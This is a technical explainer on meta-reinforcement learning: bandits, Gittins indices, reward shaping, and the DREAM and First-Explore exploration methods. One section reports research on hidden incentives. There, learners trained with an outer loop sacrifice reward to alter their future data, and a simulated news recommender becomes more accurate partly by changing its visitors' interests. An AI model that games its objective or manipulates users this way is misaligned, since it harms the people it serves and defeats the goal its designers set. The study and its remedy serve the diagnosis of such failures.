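The best learner tries the unknown arm only if it has at least four pulls left, so an agent that ignores it with three left is not over-exploiting.

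With two unknown, independent arms, the calculation must cover every combination of wins and losses on both, which is 715 combinations for 10 pulls and about 4.4 million for 100. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) argues that researchers underestimate how large a problem this method can solve. Jacko's software solved a 300-pull task in under two seconds and handled up to 1,440 pulls on a computer with about 32 GB of memory. Adding arms is a bigger obstacle than adding pulls. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the number of combinations for n arms and h pulls grows like h²ⁿ. For ten arms and 100 pulls, it is above 10²².

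The bandit in Lidayan et al. is much easier because its arms are linked. The counts can be replaced by a single number, the odds that a given arm is the good one.

### Gittins indices

For some tasks with many arms, the designer can avoid the huge table by scoring each arm separately with its Gittins index. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe the index as a way to compare each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. In a bandit, an arm's index is the guaranteed reward per step that would leave the learner indifferent between trying the arm and taking the guaranteed reward permanently.

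The caterpillar's bush shows how this works, if moving between the plants costs nothing. The bush gives 150 per step in 10% of areas and nothing in the rest, and γ is 0.95. Let w be the guaranteed reward. Taking it forever is worth 20w. Trying the bush for one step is worth 3,000 with probability 0.1, and otherwise leaves the caterpillar with the guarantee from the next step on, which is worth 19w. The two are equal when

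0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 19w = 20w

which gives w ≈ 103. The bush's average reward is only 15 per step, but its index is 103, because the caterpillar can leave if the bush turns out to be bare. The weed's index is 21, so the caterpillar should try the bush.

Always choosing the arm with the highest index is optimal, and each arm's index depends on that arm alone. Scully and Terenin give an example in which a simpler score picks the wrong box. An agent already has an offer of 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two boxes. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5, and both are otherwise empty. Looking one step ahead favours box 1, which improves the offer by 1 on average after the fee, compared with 0.6 for box 2. But box 2 has the higher index, 13 against 12, and opening it first gives a higher expected total, 11.4 against 11.3. A designer who treated the one-step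 rule as optimal would therefore mark an agent that opens box 2 first as wrong.

The theorem applies only if the options are independent, an option does not change while the agent does something else, and its reward does not depend on what the agent chose before. The caterpillar's real penalty for moving breaks the last condition, and the linked arms of the two-armed bandit break the first.

For the Gittins index to be exactly optimal in a discounted bandit, the task must also have no fixed end. When the number of pulls is fixed, a version of the index that accounts for the remaining pulls is very close to optimal, but not exactly optimal. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives a case where this index and the optimal strategy choose differently, but finds them almost indistinguishable for two arms and short tasks. *On Bayesian index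 policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) reports a similarly close match in simulations of up to 70 pulls.

### Measuring the distance from the optimum

Mikulik and colleagues used Gittins indices as the benchmark for their bandits. They could not simply check whether the network and the benchmark chose the same arm, because several policies can be equally good. When two arms are equally promising, for example, either choice is right. Their measure is therefore the difference in reward, averaged over K tasks of T steps:

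d = | (1/K) Σ (r_optimal − r_network) |

The sum runs over all steps of all K tasks. A network that picks a different arm adds to this distance only if the choice loses reward.

They computed the distance at many points during training for 10 separate runs. They also measured the distances between runs and used these to place the runs on a two-dimensional map, where every run ended up close to the Bayes-optimal agent. The same kind of map would help diagnose a shaped meta-learner. If the runs gather in one place away from the optimum, the reward probably favours a different algorithm. If they are scattered and still moving, they probably need more training.

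### Fixed histories

Regret measures how much an agent loses but doesn't show which choices caused the loss. To find those choices, a designer can feed the agent a made-up history of arms and payouts, including arms it would not have chosen, and read off the probability it gives each arm next. This is easy with an RL² agent because its weights are fixed and its memory depends only on its inputs.

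The most useful history for the two-armed bandit is a win followed by two losses on the same arm, because the Bayes-optimal agent then switches and the agent that is best under the repetition bonus stays. Other histories can rule out other explanations.

| History | Chance that A is the good arm | Bayes-optimal next pull | Best next pull with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on A | 10% | B | B |
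| Win, loss on A | 50% | either | A |
| Win, loss, loss on A | 10% | B | A |
| Win, loss on A, then win on B | 10% | B | A |

An agent that chooses the same arm again after losing on its first pull tends to repeat its first choice, which the bonus does not explain. The last row distinguishes an agent that returns to the first arm that won from one that repeats the arm that won most recently.

For a task this short, the designer can test the network on every history. There are only 349,525 before the tenth pull, which a small network can process quickly. To get the agent's exact shortfall against the Bayes-optimal agent, the designer multiplies the expected reward lost to each mistake by the probability of its history, then adds up the results. The individual terms show which mistakes matter. A wrong choice after a history that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to the shortfall, and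 training does little to correct it.

The right answers depend on the task distribution. Suppose the arms are independent and each payout probability is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. After a win and a loss on arm A, with B untested and two pulls left, both arms have a 50% chance of paying. But pulling B first is better because the agent learns more from it. Its expected reward over the two pulls is 1.083, against 1.050 for pulling A first. In the linked bandit, the two arms are equally good choices after the same history.

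Testing a single checkpoint cannot show whether a wrong choice comes from the reward or from too little training. Repeating the test during training helps distinguish the two, because an undertrained agent should become more likely to switch after a win and two losses, while an agent trained with the repetition bonus should become less likely to switch.

### Changing the bonus and the length of the task

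If the bonus causes the agent to stay, a smaller bonus should make it leave sooner. A designer can train agents with several bonus sizes, including zero, and count how many losses in a row each agent sees before it leaves the first option that won. If the number does not change with the bonus size, something else is making the agents stay.

This test needs new training runs, because switching the bonus off after training changes nothing. The test also applies outside bandits, since the bonus in Mountain Car was harmful only at some sizes.

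Lengthening the task should also widen the gap in regret that the bonus causes. But the best algorithm can change with task length, so the designer has to work out the optimum for each length.

*Learning Not to Learn* shows how abruptly the learned algorithm can change. In its bandit, one arm always pays 0, and the other arm's average payout varies between tasks, usually below 0 but sometimes well above it. The best learner either tests the uncertain arm or never pulls it, depending on how much that average varies, how noisy the payouts are and how many pulls the agent has. To count exploration, the paper tested its agents on tasks where the certain arm was always better, so any pull of the other arm was exploratory. The RL² agents mostly explored when exploring was optimal in theory.

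Near the boundary, however, the result depended on the random seed. Of 1,000 networks trained on a task where exploring was slightly better, many never tried the uncertain arm, although the only pseudo-reward was an entropy bonus that fell during training. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks behaved alike. So a few runs that fail to explore under a shaped reward do not show that the shaping caused the failure. The designer needs to compare them with runs without shaping, and to use enough runs to see both strategies. If one run in five ends up with a particular strategy, a set of five runs will miss it about a third of the time.

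Training a separate agent for each task length may take more compute than testing one agent on several lengths, but it avoids the drop in performance that can occur when the test and training lengths differ. In the grid worlds of *Learning Not to Learn*, agents did worse the further the test length was from the training length, even without reward shaping. The bandit agents of Mikulik and colleagues still did well when tasks grew from 20 pulls to 30, so the problem depends on the task.

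### Comparing internal states

Two agents can make the same choices for different reasons, so they may choose differently on new tasks. Mikulik and colleagues therefore compared what the agents keep in memory. They treated each agent as a machine with a state, a rule for updating it after each observation, and a rule for choosing an output from it. One machine simulates another if every state of the second can be matched to a state of the first that gives the same outputs, and the states still match after every update. Two machines are equivalent if each simulates the other.

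In practice the match is approximate. The team fed the same histories to a trained network and the Bayes-optimal agent, then trained a small network to translate the states of one into those of the other. They measured the error in the translated states and how much reward an agent lost by acting on them.

The Bayes-optimal agent simulated the trained networks well. The trained networks simulated the Bayes-optimal agent less accurately, probably because they remember more than they need. When predicting coin tosses, a Bayes-optimal agent ends up in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, because only the counts matter. A trained network may end up in different states, and nothing in its reward discourages this.

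In the bandits, untrained networks also did well on part of the test, and the error in their translated states was often no higher than after training. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own state, so a translator can recover the win and loss counts from it. Being able to read the correct odds from an agent's memory therefore doesn't prove that the agent uses them.

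*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a wider range of tasks, including bandits whose payouts change over time. RL² agents often came close to the best possible return even though their states did not match the Bayes-optimal ones. The match was closer for agents with an extra network trained to predict the next observation and reward.

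In a bandit with eleven arms and six pulls, one of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays little, but the amount identifies the arm that pays 5. RL² learned to pull the eleventh arm first but then failed to use the information consistently, which a count of exploratory pulls would not have revealed.

The choice of histories matters when testing for over-exploitation. Mikulik and colleagues took theirs from the trained network, while Kuo and colleagues took them from the Bayes-optimal agent. An agent that never leaves its first winning arm doesn't go on to try the other one, so its own histories would leave out the situations in which its choices are most revealing. The state comparison alone could miss over-exploitation, since an agent can remember the right odds and still stay with an arm for the bonus, but the test of rewards should catch it. Neither team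 tested agents trained with a shaping term other than an entropy bonus.

### Incentives that appear with the outer loop

A meta-learner can also start to pursue an unintended strategy when the designer has not changed the reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can improve their scores by changing the data they see later. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and they tested whether adding an outer loop would make the learner act on it.

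The outer loop was population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. It ranks the learners by the same loss or reward they train on.

They wrote two unit tests, each with an intended strategy and a more profitable one that the learner should ignore.

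- **Prediction.** The learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best guess for each is 0. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 on the next step. The bad guess adds at least 0.25 to the squared error now and makes the next prediction easier.
- **A game against its own past.** The agent chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on what it chose last time. The discount factor is 0, so it should care only about the current step.

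| Last choice | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more right away than cooperating, so an agent that ignores the future should defect. But an agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5.

Without the outer loop, the learners almost always behaved as intended. With population-based training, they often gave up reward early to get more later, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements. The outer loop selects learners by their performance after several steps, and by then the early sacrifice has led to higher reward.

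This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared when the outer loop replaced learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so cooperation tends to come with higher rewards. Q-learning can make the same mistake without an outer loop. With a discount factor of 0 and a particular starting point, 10 of 30 Q-learning agents learned to cooperate most of the time.

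Logging the true return would not reveal this, because these tests contain no pseudo-reward and the learner that fails gets a better score. The designer has to build a task in which the unintended strategy is obvious from the behaviour.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They run several copies of the environment and move each learner to a different copy at every step, so the benefit of a learner's sacrifice goes to the next learner in that copy. In both unit tests, this reduced the unintended behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. It worked less well for populations of 10 with replacement at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also prevented any of the Q-learning agents from cooperating more than half the time.

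Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site that predicts which articles its visitors will click. Showing people an article makes them more interested in similar ones, and visitors who like what they see return more often. The recommender can therefore become more accurate either by predicting better or by making its audience more predictable. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but visitors' interests and the mix of visitors also changed more. These changes were larger even when recommenders with more than 60% accuracy were compared with equally accurate ones trained without population-based training.

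Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. This is probably because the audiences in the different copies become less alike over time, so a good prediction in one copy is a bad one in the next. A remedy that passes a unit test can therefore fail in a more realistic setting, although the unit tests were right that population-based training would cause problems there.

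### When nobody knows the optimum

For most tasks nobody can compute the best algorithm, but if another agent earns a higher true return than the learned algorithm, the difference is a lower bound on how far the learned algorithm falls short of the best one. In Norman and Clune's ten-armed bandit, Thompson sampling earned 67 more than RL², so RL² was at least 67 below the best possible return. The return of an agent that knows the task in advance is an upper bound, so a shaped agent whose return is close to it has little left to gain.

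The designer can also remove the pseudo-reward and continue training. If the true return rises, the shaped agent was not the best available. If it stays flat, the agent may be the best available, or it may be stuck with a strategy that small changes cannot improve, like the networks in *Learning Not to Learn* that never explored.

Some mistakes can be found without a benchmark. In a bandit with fixed payout probabilities, the order of past pulls carries no information about which arm is better. A designer can show the agent a win and a loss on A followed by two wins on B, and then the same four pulls with B first. A good learner chooses B both times, but an agent that sticks with the first arm that won chooses A after the first sequence and B after the second.

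Comparing internal states doesn't require an optimal agent. Mikulik and colleagues note that their method can compare any two agents, so a designer could compare one trained with the shaping term to one trained without it. A difference would not show which agent is better. In complex tasks, it is also hard to generate histories that cover enough of what an agent might experience.

The designer can test a language-model agent by editing its transcript. For example, the designer could give Normann and colleagues' agents a transcript in which a familiar action has already failed three times, and see whether they keep repeating it. If a model trained with the speed bonus repeats the action more often than one trained on success alone, the bonus has probably made the model slower to give up on a first guess.

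## Guiding a meta-learner without changing its goal

A shaping term speeds up training by correcting a mistake that the half-trained learner makes. In the unshaped two-armed bandit, A2C at first overestimated the value of trying the other arm, so a potential that favoured the first arm to win helped. The same potential would slow down a learner that already explores too little. The designer therefore has to work out what the learner is misjudging before choosing which behaviour to reward.

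### Two kinds of value

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a learner's situation into two parts. Write V\*(s, h) for the expected return of the Bayes-optimal algorithm from state s after history h, and h₀ for the history at the start of a task. The value of opportunity is what the state would be worth to a learner that has found out nothing yet:

VOO = V\*(s, h₀)

The value of information is what the history adds to that:

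VOI = V\*(s, h) − V\*(s, h₀)

The two add up to V\*(s, h).

When the caterpillar is on its weed, the value of opportunity is 600, the expected return of going to look at the bush. If the caterpillar somehow learned there that the bush was bare, this value would fall to 420, so the value of that information is −180. Learning that the bush had food would raise it to 2,845, so the value of that information is 2,245. Information can therefore have a negative value in a particular task, but its average value over the 90% of areas that are bare and the 10% that are rich is 62.5, the same as the explorer's regret.

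Information that could never change the return has no value, however surprising it is. A bonus for prediction error therefore fails when the agent can watch a noisy television, because it rewards the agent for watching unpredictable noise that doesn't affect the return.

Lidayan and colleagues sort common pseudo-rewards by the part of the value they signal. A bonus for getting closer to a visible goal signals opportunity. The agent learns nothing new by walking towards the goal, but states near it are worth more, which an untrained agent doesn't know. A penalty for surprising observations also signals opportunity, since it marks some states as worth less than an untrained agent would assume. This penalty can help a driverless taxi avoid erratic drivers, but if the changing adverts in Times Square also count as surprising, the taxi will make pointless detours around a safe destination.

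A reward for completing a subtask for the first time, such as chopping wood in the game Crafter, signals both that the agent now knows how to get wood, which it will need again, and that it has a piece of wood.

In a bandit, the value of opportunity is the same whichever arm the agent pulls, so only a signal about information can help.

As in a single task, the ideal potential would be V\* itself. But a designer who could compute V\* would not need a meta-learner, so in practice the potential roughly approximates one or both parts of V\*.

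### Turning a bonus into a potential

According to Lidayan and colleagues, almost any pseudo-reward can be converted into a potential-based one. For meta-training, the recipe has five steps.

1. Name the quantity that the bonus was meant to track. For a bonus of 1 for each new arm, it is the number of different arms tried.
2. Use that quantity as the potential, and at each step pay γ times its new value minus its old value.
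3. Take γ from the outer algorithm.
4. Set the potential to zero at the last step of the task.
5. Give the payments to the outer algorithm only, so that the agent's inputs contain true rewards alone.

Here is the recipe at work on a new bandit with three arms, five pulls and γ = 0.9. Arm A always pays 0.6. Arms B and C each pay 1 on every pull in 10% of tasks and nothing in the others, independently of each other. Staying with A for all five pulls returns

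0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) ≈ 2.46

An agent that tries A, B and C in turn and then keeps the best arm earns a return of about 1.71. The other arms are good too rarely to be worth trying, so the Bayes-optimal algorithm always pulls A.

With the direct bonus of 1 for each new arm, the agent that tries all three arms collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 in bonuses, and the agent that stays with the first arm collects 1. The extra 1.71 outweighs the 0.75 of true return lost by exploring, so the best algorithm under the direct bonus over-explores by trying all three arms.

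The table shows the shaping rewards when the potential is the number of different arms tried. The running total is the sum of these rewards so far, discounted to the start of the task.

| Pull | Arms tried (stays with A) | Payment | Running total | Arms tried (tries all three) | Payment | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.62 |
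| 3 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.73 | 3 | 0.7 | 2.19 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.66 | 3 | −0.3 | 1.97 |
| 5 | set to 0 | −1 | 0 | set to 0 | −3 | 0 |

After three pulls, the agent that tries everything is ahead by about 1.46 in pseudo-reward. By the end, each agent's pseudo-reward sums to zero, so the ranking depends only on the true returns of 2.46 and 1.71.

The cancellation depends on the payments the outer algorithm receives, which other parts of the training code can alter. Suppose the code clips pseudo-rewards to between −1 and 1. The final payment of −3 becomes −1, and the agent that tries everything ends with 1.31 instead of 0. The agent that stays still ends with 0, because all its payments are within the limits. Since 1.31 is more than 0.75, clipping brings the over-exploration back. Dividing rewards by a running estimate of their size could cause a similar problem, because early and late payments would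 be divided by different amounts. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* includes reward normalisation among the parts of modern training that can affect the shaping guarantees.

A simple test catches all of these errors. The designer runs several agents that behave differently, including a random one, and adds up each agent's discounted pseudo-rewards after all processing. Every agent should get the same total in a given task.

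Some bonuses need only a small change to become potential-based. Information gain rewards the agent for reducing the entropy, or uncertainty, of its beliefs about the environment. Lidayan and colleagues note that this is already a potential-based term for γ = 1, with the agent's certainty as the potential. In a discounted task, the next potential must also be multiplied by γ. The final potential must be set to zero, since otherwise the agent keeps a reward for being certain when it can no longer use that knowledge.

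In the three-armed example, the potential doesn't change which learner is best, but it would probably slow training down because it encourages half-trained agents to try arms that the best learner ignores. If B and C each gave rewards in more than about 27% of tasks, trying one of them would be worthwhile and the same potential would help. Whether it helps depends on the task distribution, because the potential counts only how many arms the agent has tried.

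### When the learner gets stuck

Potentials do less for a learner that has stopped exploring. In Norman and Clune's ten-armed bandit, most RL² agents settled on the first arm, which gives a guaranteed reward of 0.5, because exploring loses reward for an agent that can't yet use what it finds. A potential lowers every episode's total reward by the same amount, so exploring still scores worse for that agent. A potential might get the agent past this stage by correcting the critic's early errors, but Norman and Clune did not test one.

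*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in learning to explore. The reward for exploring depends on how well the agent uses what it finds, but the agent can learn to use information only if it has already found some.

In the paper's simplest example, the agent takes one exploratory action and then one action that can earn a reward. Only one of the exploratory actions reveals which task the agent is in, and each task rewards only one action. An agent in the style of RL², with a table of values instead of a network, estimates the value of the revealing action from the rewards that follow it. Those rewards are low at first because the agent hasn't learned which action each task rewards. It then takes the revealing action only by chance, about once in A/ε episodes if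 there are A actions and a share ε of choices is random. With 8 actions and 10% random choices, that is once in 80 episodes, so the agent is very slow to learn how to use what the action reveals.

One remedy is to give exploration its own objective. The right objective depends on which episodes count when the agent is in use. Grigsby and colleagues explain that some researchers score an agent on its total return from the first episode, while others let it explore for some unscored episodes first. A robot chef that the manufacturer can leave alone in a kitchen overnight fits the second case.

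### DREAM: exploring for what the task requires

Liu and colleagues designed their method, DREAM, for the setting with a free exploration episode. It uses a label for each training task, which can be as simple as a serial number for each training kitchen. Training has two parts that run at the same time.

**Learning what matters.** An encoder network turns the task's label μ into a code z, and an exploitation policy acts on the current state and z. Both train on the true reward, minus a penalty on how much z reveals about the label:

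expected return − λ I(z; μ)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In practice, Liu and colleagues add random noise to the code and penalise its size, so any detail that doesn't improve the return shrinks until the noise hides it. In a kitchen, the code should keep the location of the ingredients and lose the colour of the walls. The exploitation policy can learn before the agent explores well, because the label already identifies the kitchen.

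**Learning to find it.** A decoder network g guesses the code from the history of the exploration episode. The exploration policy gets a reward for each step that improves the guess:

‖f(μ) − g(before)‖² − ‖f(μ) − g(after)‖² − c

where f(μ) is the code without noise and c is a small penalty per step. After training, when there is no useful label, the exploitation policy uses the decoder's guess instead.

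Apart from the penalty, DREAM's exploration reward is a difference between successive scores, like a potential-based term. Without discounting, these differences add up to the decoder's first error minus its last. A designer who shaped the true reward with this term would have to remove that total to keep the goal unchanged. DREAM keeps it because the exploration policy is meant to maximize it. That policy trains only on the exploration reward, and the first episode's true reward doesn't count.

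Liu and colleagues prove that if training finds the optimum of both objectives, the agent gets as much reward after its exploration episode as a policy given the task from the start. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the solution, that the exploration episode is long enough, and that the agent can reach everything it needs to see. They also prove that DREAM needs far fewer samples than RL² in the simple example with one revealing action. This advantage grows in proportion to the number of tasks and exponentially with the number of steps.

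They then tested DREAM on tasks where a good exploration episode looks nothing like a good attempt at the task. In one, four coloured buses each lead near a different goal, and their destinations change between tasks. The grey buses' destinations also change, but are never useful. DREAM learned to ride three of the coloured buses and infer the fourth destination. Without the penalty on the code, it rode the grey buses and ran out of steps. A bonus for information gain would have had the same weakness, because the grey buses provide plenty of information that doesn't help with the task.

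The main comparison was with E-RL², a version of RL² that ignores the reward from the exploration episode, as the search agents in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* can optionally do. On the bus task, E-RL² did no better than an agent that never explored. Ignoring the exploration reward wasn't enough, because E-RL² still learns how to explore from the reward its own exploitation earns. In a cooking task with 64 possible arrangements of ingredients, DREAM earned 3.8 times as much reward as E-RL². In a 3D world where the agent has to walk round a barrier and read a sign, only DREAM learned to read it. The other agents avoided every object because picking up the wrong one was penalized. All these results come from three training runs per method.

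DREAM needs task labels during training, and it must see each task often enough for the label to be informative. The labels don't have to be perfect. When Liu and colleagues gave each task three different labels at random, the final return didn't change. Norman and Clune raise a more serious objection, that if every training task is new, its label gives the encoder no usable information. They add that, for the same reason, DREAM can't transfer its skills from easy training tasks to harder ones.

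The exploration episode is also free only in the objective. In a customer's kitchen, a broken plate during that episode is still broken.

### First-Explore: two policies, combined afterwards

Norman and Clune's method, First-Explore, needs no labels and is meant to maximize total return over all episodes. It trains one policy to explore and one to exploit. The two share a transformer network and differ only in its last layer.

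Training alternates between them. The explore policy plays an episode, which goes into the shared memory. The exploit policy then plays one episode using that memory, and its episode is thrown away afterwards. Each policy learns by copying its own successes:

- The exploit policy copies episodes whose return matches or beats the best so far in that task.
- The explore policy copies episodes after which the exploit policy sets a new best.

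Training doesn't push the explore policy to avoid losing reward, even when an exploration episode loses a lot. After training, Norman and Clune test different values of k, exploring for k episodes and exploiting for the rest, and keep the value with the highest total return on new tasks. This takes little extra compute because the policies don't change.

The table gives total return over a task, averaged over five training runs. In the bandit and the grid, Norman and Clune also tested a version where early exploration does not lower reward on average.

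| Task | First-Explore | Best other meta-learner |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-armed bandit, exploring costs reward | 127.7 | 56.1 (RL²) |
| Ten-armed bandit, exploring is free | 128.4 | 117.9 (RL²) |
| Dark grid, exploring costs reward | 2.0 | 0.2 (RL², VariBAD) |
| Dark grid, exploring is free | 11.1 | 9.6 (VariBAD) |
| Maze | 0.47 | 0.07 (HyperX) |

In the bandit where exploring means giving up reward, First-Explore also beat Thompson sampling, which scored 123.3. It used about ten pulls to find a good arm and then switched abruptly to pulling it.

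First-Explore has two policies, but its network and training also differ from those of the other methods. The differences in network and training may explain its lead of about 10 in the bandit when exploring didn't reduce reward, but they can't easily explain its lead of over 70 when it did. Having separate policies probably accounts for most of that larger lead.

On the grid, a perfect first exploration episode covers 9 of the 81 squares and finds 8/9 of an object on average. With nine episodes left, each object found is worth −1 + 9/3 = 2, so exploring perfectly once and then only exploiting can earn at most 1.78. First-Explore explored twice and earned 2.0, more than this maximum.

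The maze tests the same problem with harder perception. The agent sees distances to the walls and three possible goals. Each goal gives +1 with a 30% chance and −1 otherwise. The agent has four episodes and can collect one goal in each. Trying a goal in the first episode has an expected return of −0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.5. If that goal is bad, trying another in the second episode has an expected return of −0.4 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.2, and a third try isn't worthwhile. The best possible expected return is therefore 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.64, compared with First-Explore's 0.47. RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot and scored 0 in every run.

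First-Explore has several weaknesses, most of which Norman and Clune acknowledge. The explore policy gets credit only for the next exploit episode, so it can't plan exploration over several episodes. In their example of exploring a plain from its centre over four days, walking in a spiral covers as much ground on the first day as exploring one quarter of the plain, but leaves more old ground to cross on the second. They suggest giving credit for later exploit episodes too. The explore policy also ignores penalties, so a robot chef trained this way might try things that endanger people in a real kitchen.

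The number of exploration episodes is the same for every task, which can increase regret. In the linked two-armed bandit with 10 pulls, suppose the explore policy makes the first pull and the exploit policy then relies only on that result, as its training would teach it to. The first pull has an expected regret of 0.4. It identifies the wrong arm 10% of the time, so the other nine pulls add 9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.72. The total is 1.12, compared with 0.90 for the agent that the repetition bonus taught to over-exploit and 0.62 for the Bayes-optimal agent. More exploration pulls don't help if they are split equally between the two arms, which may happen because their own rewards don't count. The Bayes-optimal agent has no separate phases and learns from every pull.

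The methods also took longer to train. First-Explore ran for 50 hours on the grid and 75 on the maze, while the others ran for 10 and had stopped improving by then.

### Keeping the bonus out of the final policy

A designer can also keep an ordinary exploration bonus by training separate policies for exploration and exploitation. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) train an exploration policy on the true reward plus a bonus, while training an exploitation policy on the true reward alone, using the data that the exploration policy collects. The bonus affects which data the exploitation policy sees but is not part of its objective.

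The tests used single tasks, with bonus weights from 0.01 to 100. Ordinary training with a bonus was very sensitive to the weight. The separate exploitation policy usually worked over a wider range, and on some of the harder tasks it needed up to 40% fewer episodes. But the average return did not improve in every task. In a corridor where the agent has to stop at a goal halfway along, with 30 cells on either side, the return rose from 0.64 to 0.97 with a curiosity bonus. In a 20 × 20 grid with its reward in one corner, it fell from 0.74 to 0.42 with a bonus for rarely visited states.

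The exploitation policy learns from actions recorded by the exploration policy. It weights each action by how much more or less likely it would have been than the exploration policy to take that action. If the two policies drift apart, these weights become very large or very small, and training becomes unstable. Schäfer and colleagues found that penalizing this drift reduced the instability, and that with the penalty the exploration policy could train on the bonus alone.

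In meta-training, the equivalent would be to record an agent that receives a bonus as it plays the tasks, then train the final agent on the true rewards in those recordings. The target would still be the Bayes-optimal algorithm. Rentschler and Roberts did something similar with recordings of random play. An agent with a bonus could produce better recordings on larger tasks, but Schäfer and colleagues did not test their method on a meta-learner.

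### Comparing the options

The table compares the main options for a designer whose goal is a good learned algorithm.

| Option | What it guarantees | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based term | The best algorithm stays the same for any set of tasks | Matching discounts, a zero at the end, payments that reach the outer algorithm unaltered | A poor signal slows training, and a learner that is stuck may stay stuck |
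| Bonus that falls to zero | The final objective is the true reward | A bonus weight and a schedule for lowering it | The agent reaches the end of the schedule without having learned to use what it finds |
| DREAM | After a free exploration episode, the return of a policy that knows the task, under the proof's assumptions | A label for each training task and a free episode | Every episode counts, or each training task appears only once |
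| First-Explore | No proof | Two policies, longer training and a search for the best k | Exploring is dangerous, needs planning over several episodes, or should stop at different times in different tasks |
| No bonus | The objective is the true reward throughout | Tasks that last long enough, enough memory, and some source of exploration | True rewards are too rare, or exploring loses reward at first |

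A bonus that falls to zero and a potential-based term can both end with the right objective. The potential-based term gives the right algorithm the highest return throughout training, whereas a falling bonus may favor a different algorithm until late in training, when the agent has to change its behavior while it still can. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* notes a corresponding limit of PIES, a single-task method that also keeps the best policy by reducing its bonus to zero, so it can't help an agent for as long as the agent needs.

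The simplest start is a run without shaping, scored against the best available benchmark. If the true return climbs towards the benchmark too slowly, a potential is the safest thing to try, since a bad choice of signal wastes compute but doesn't change which agent is best. If the return levels off early and the agent hardly explores, the designer should check whether exploring loses reward before the agent can use what it finds. Norman and Clune test for this by changing the rewards so that exploring loses nothing at first, then training again. If the return jumps, as RL²'s did in their bandit, the designer has reason to train a second policy despite the extra training.
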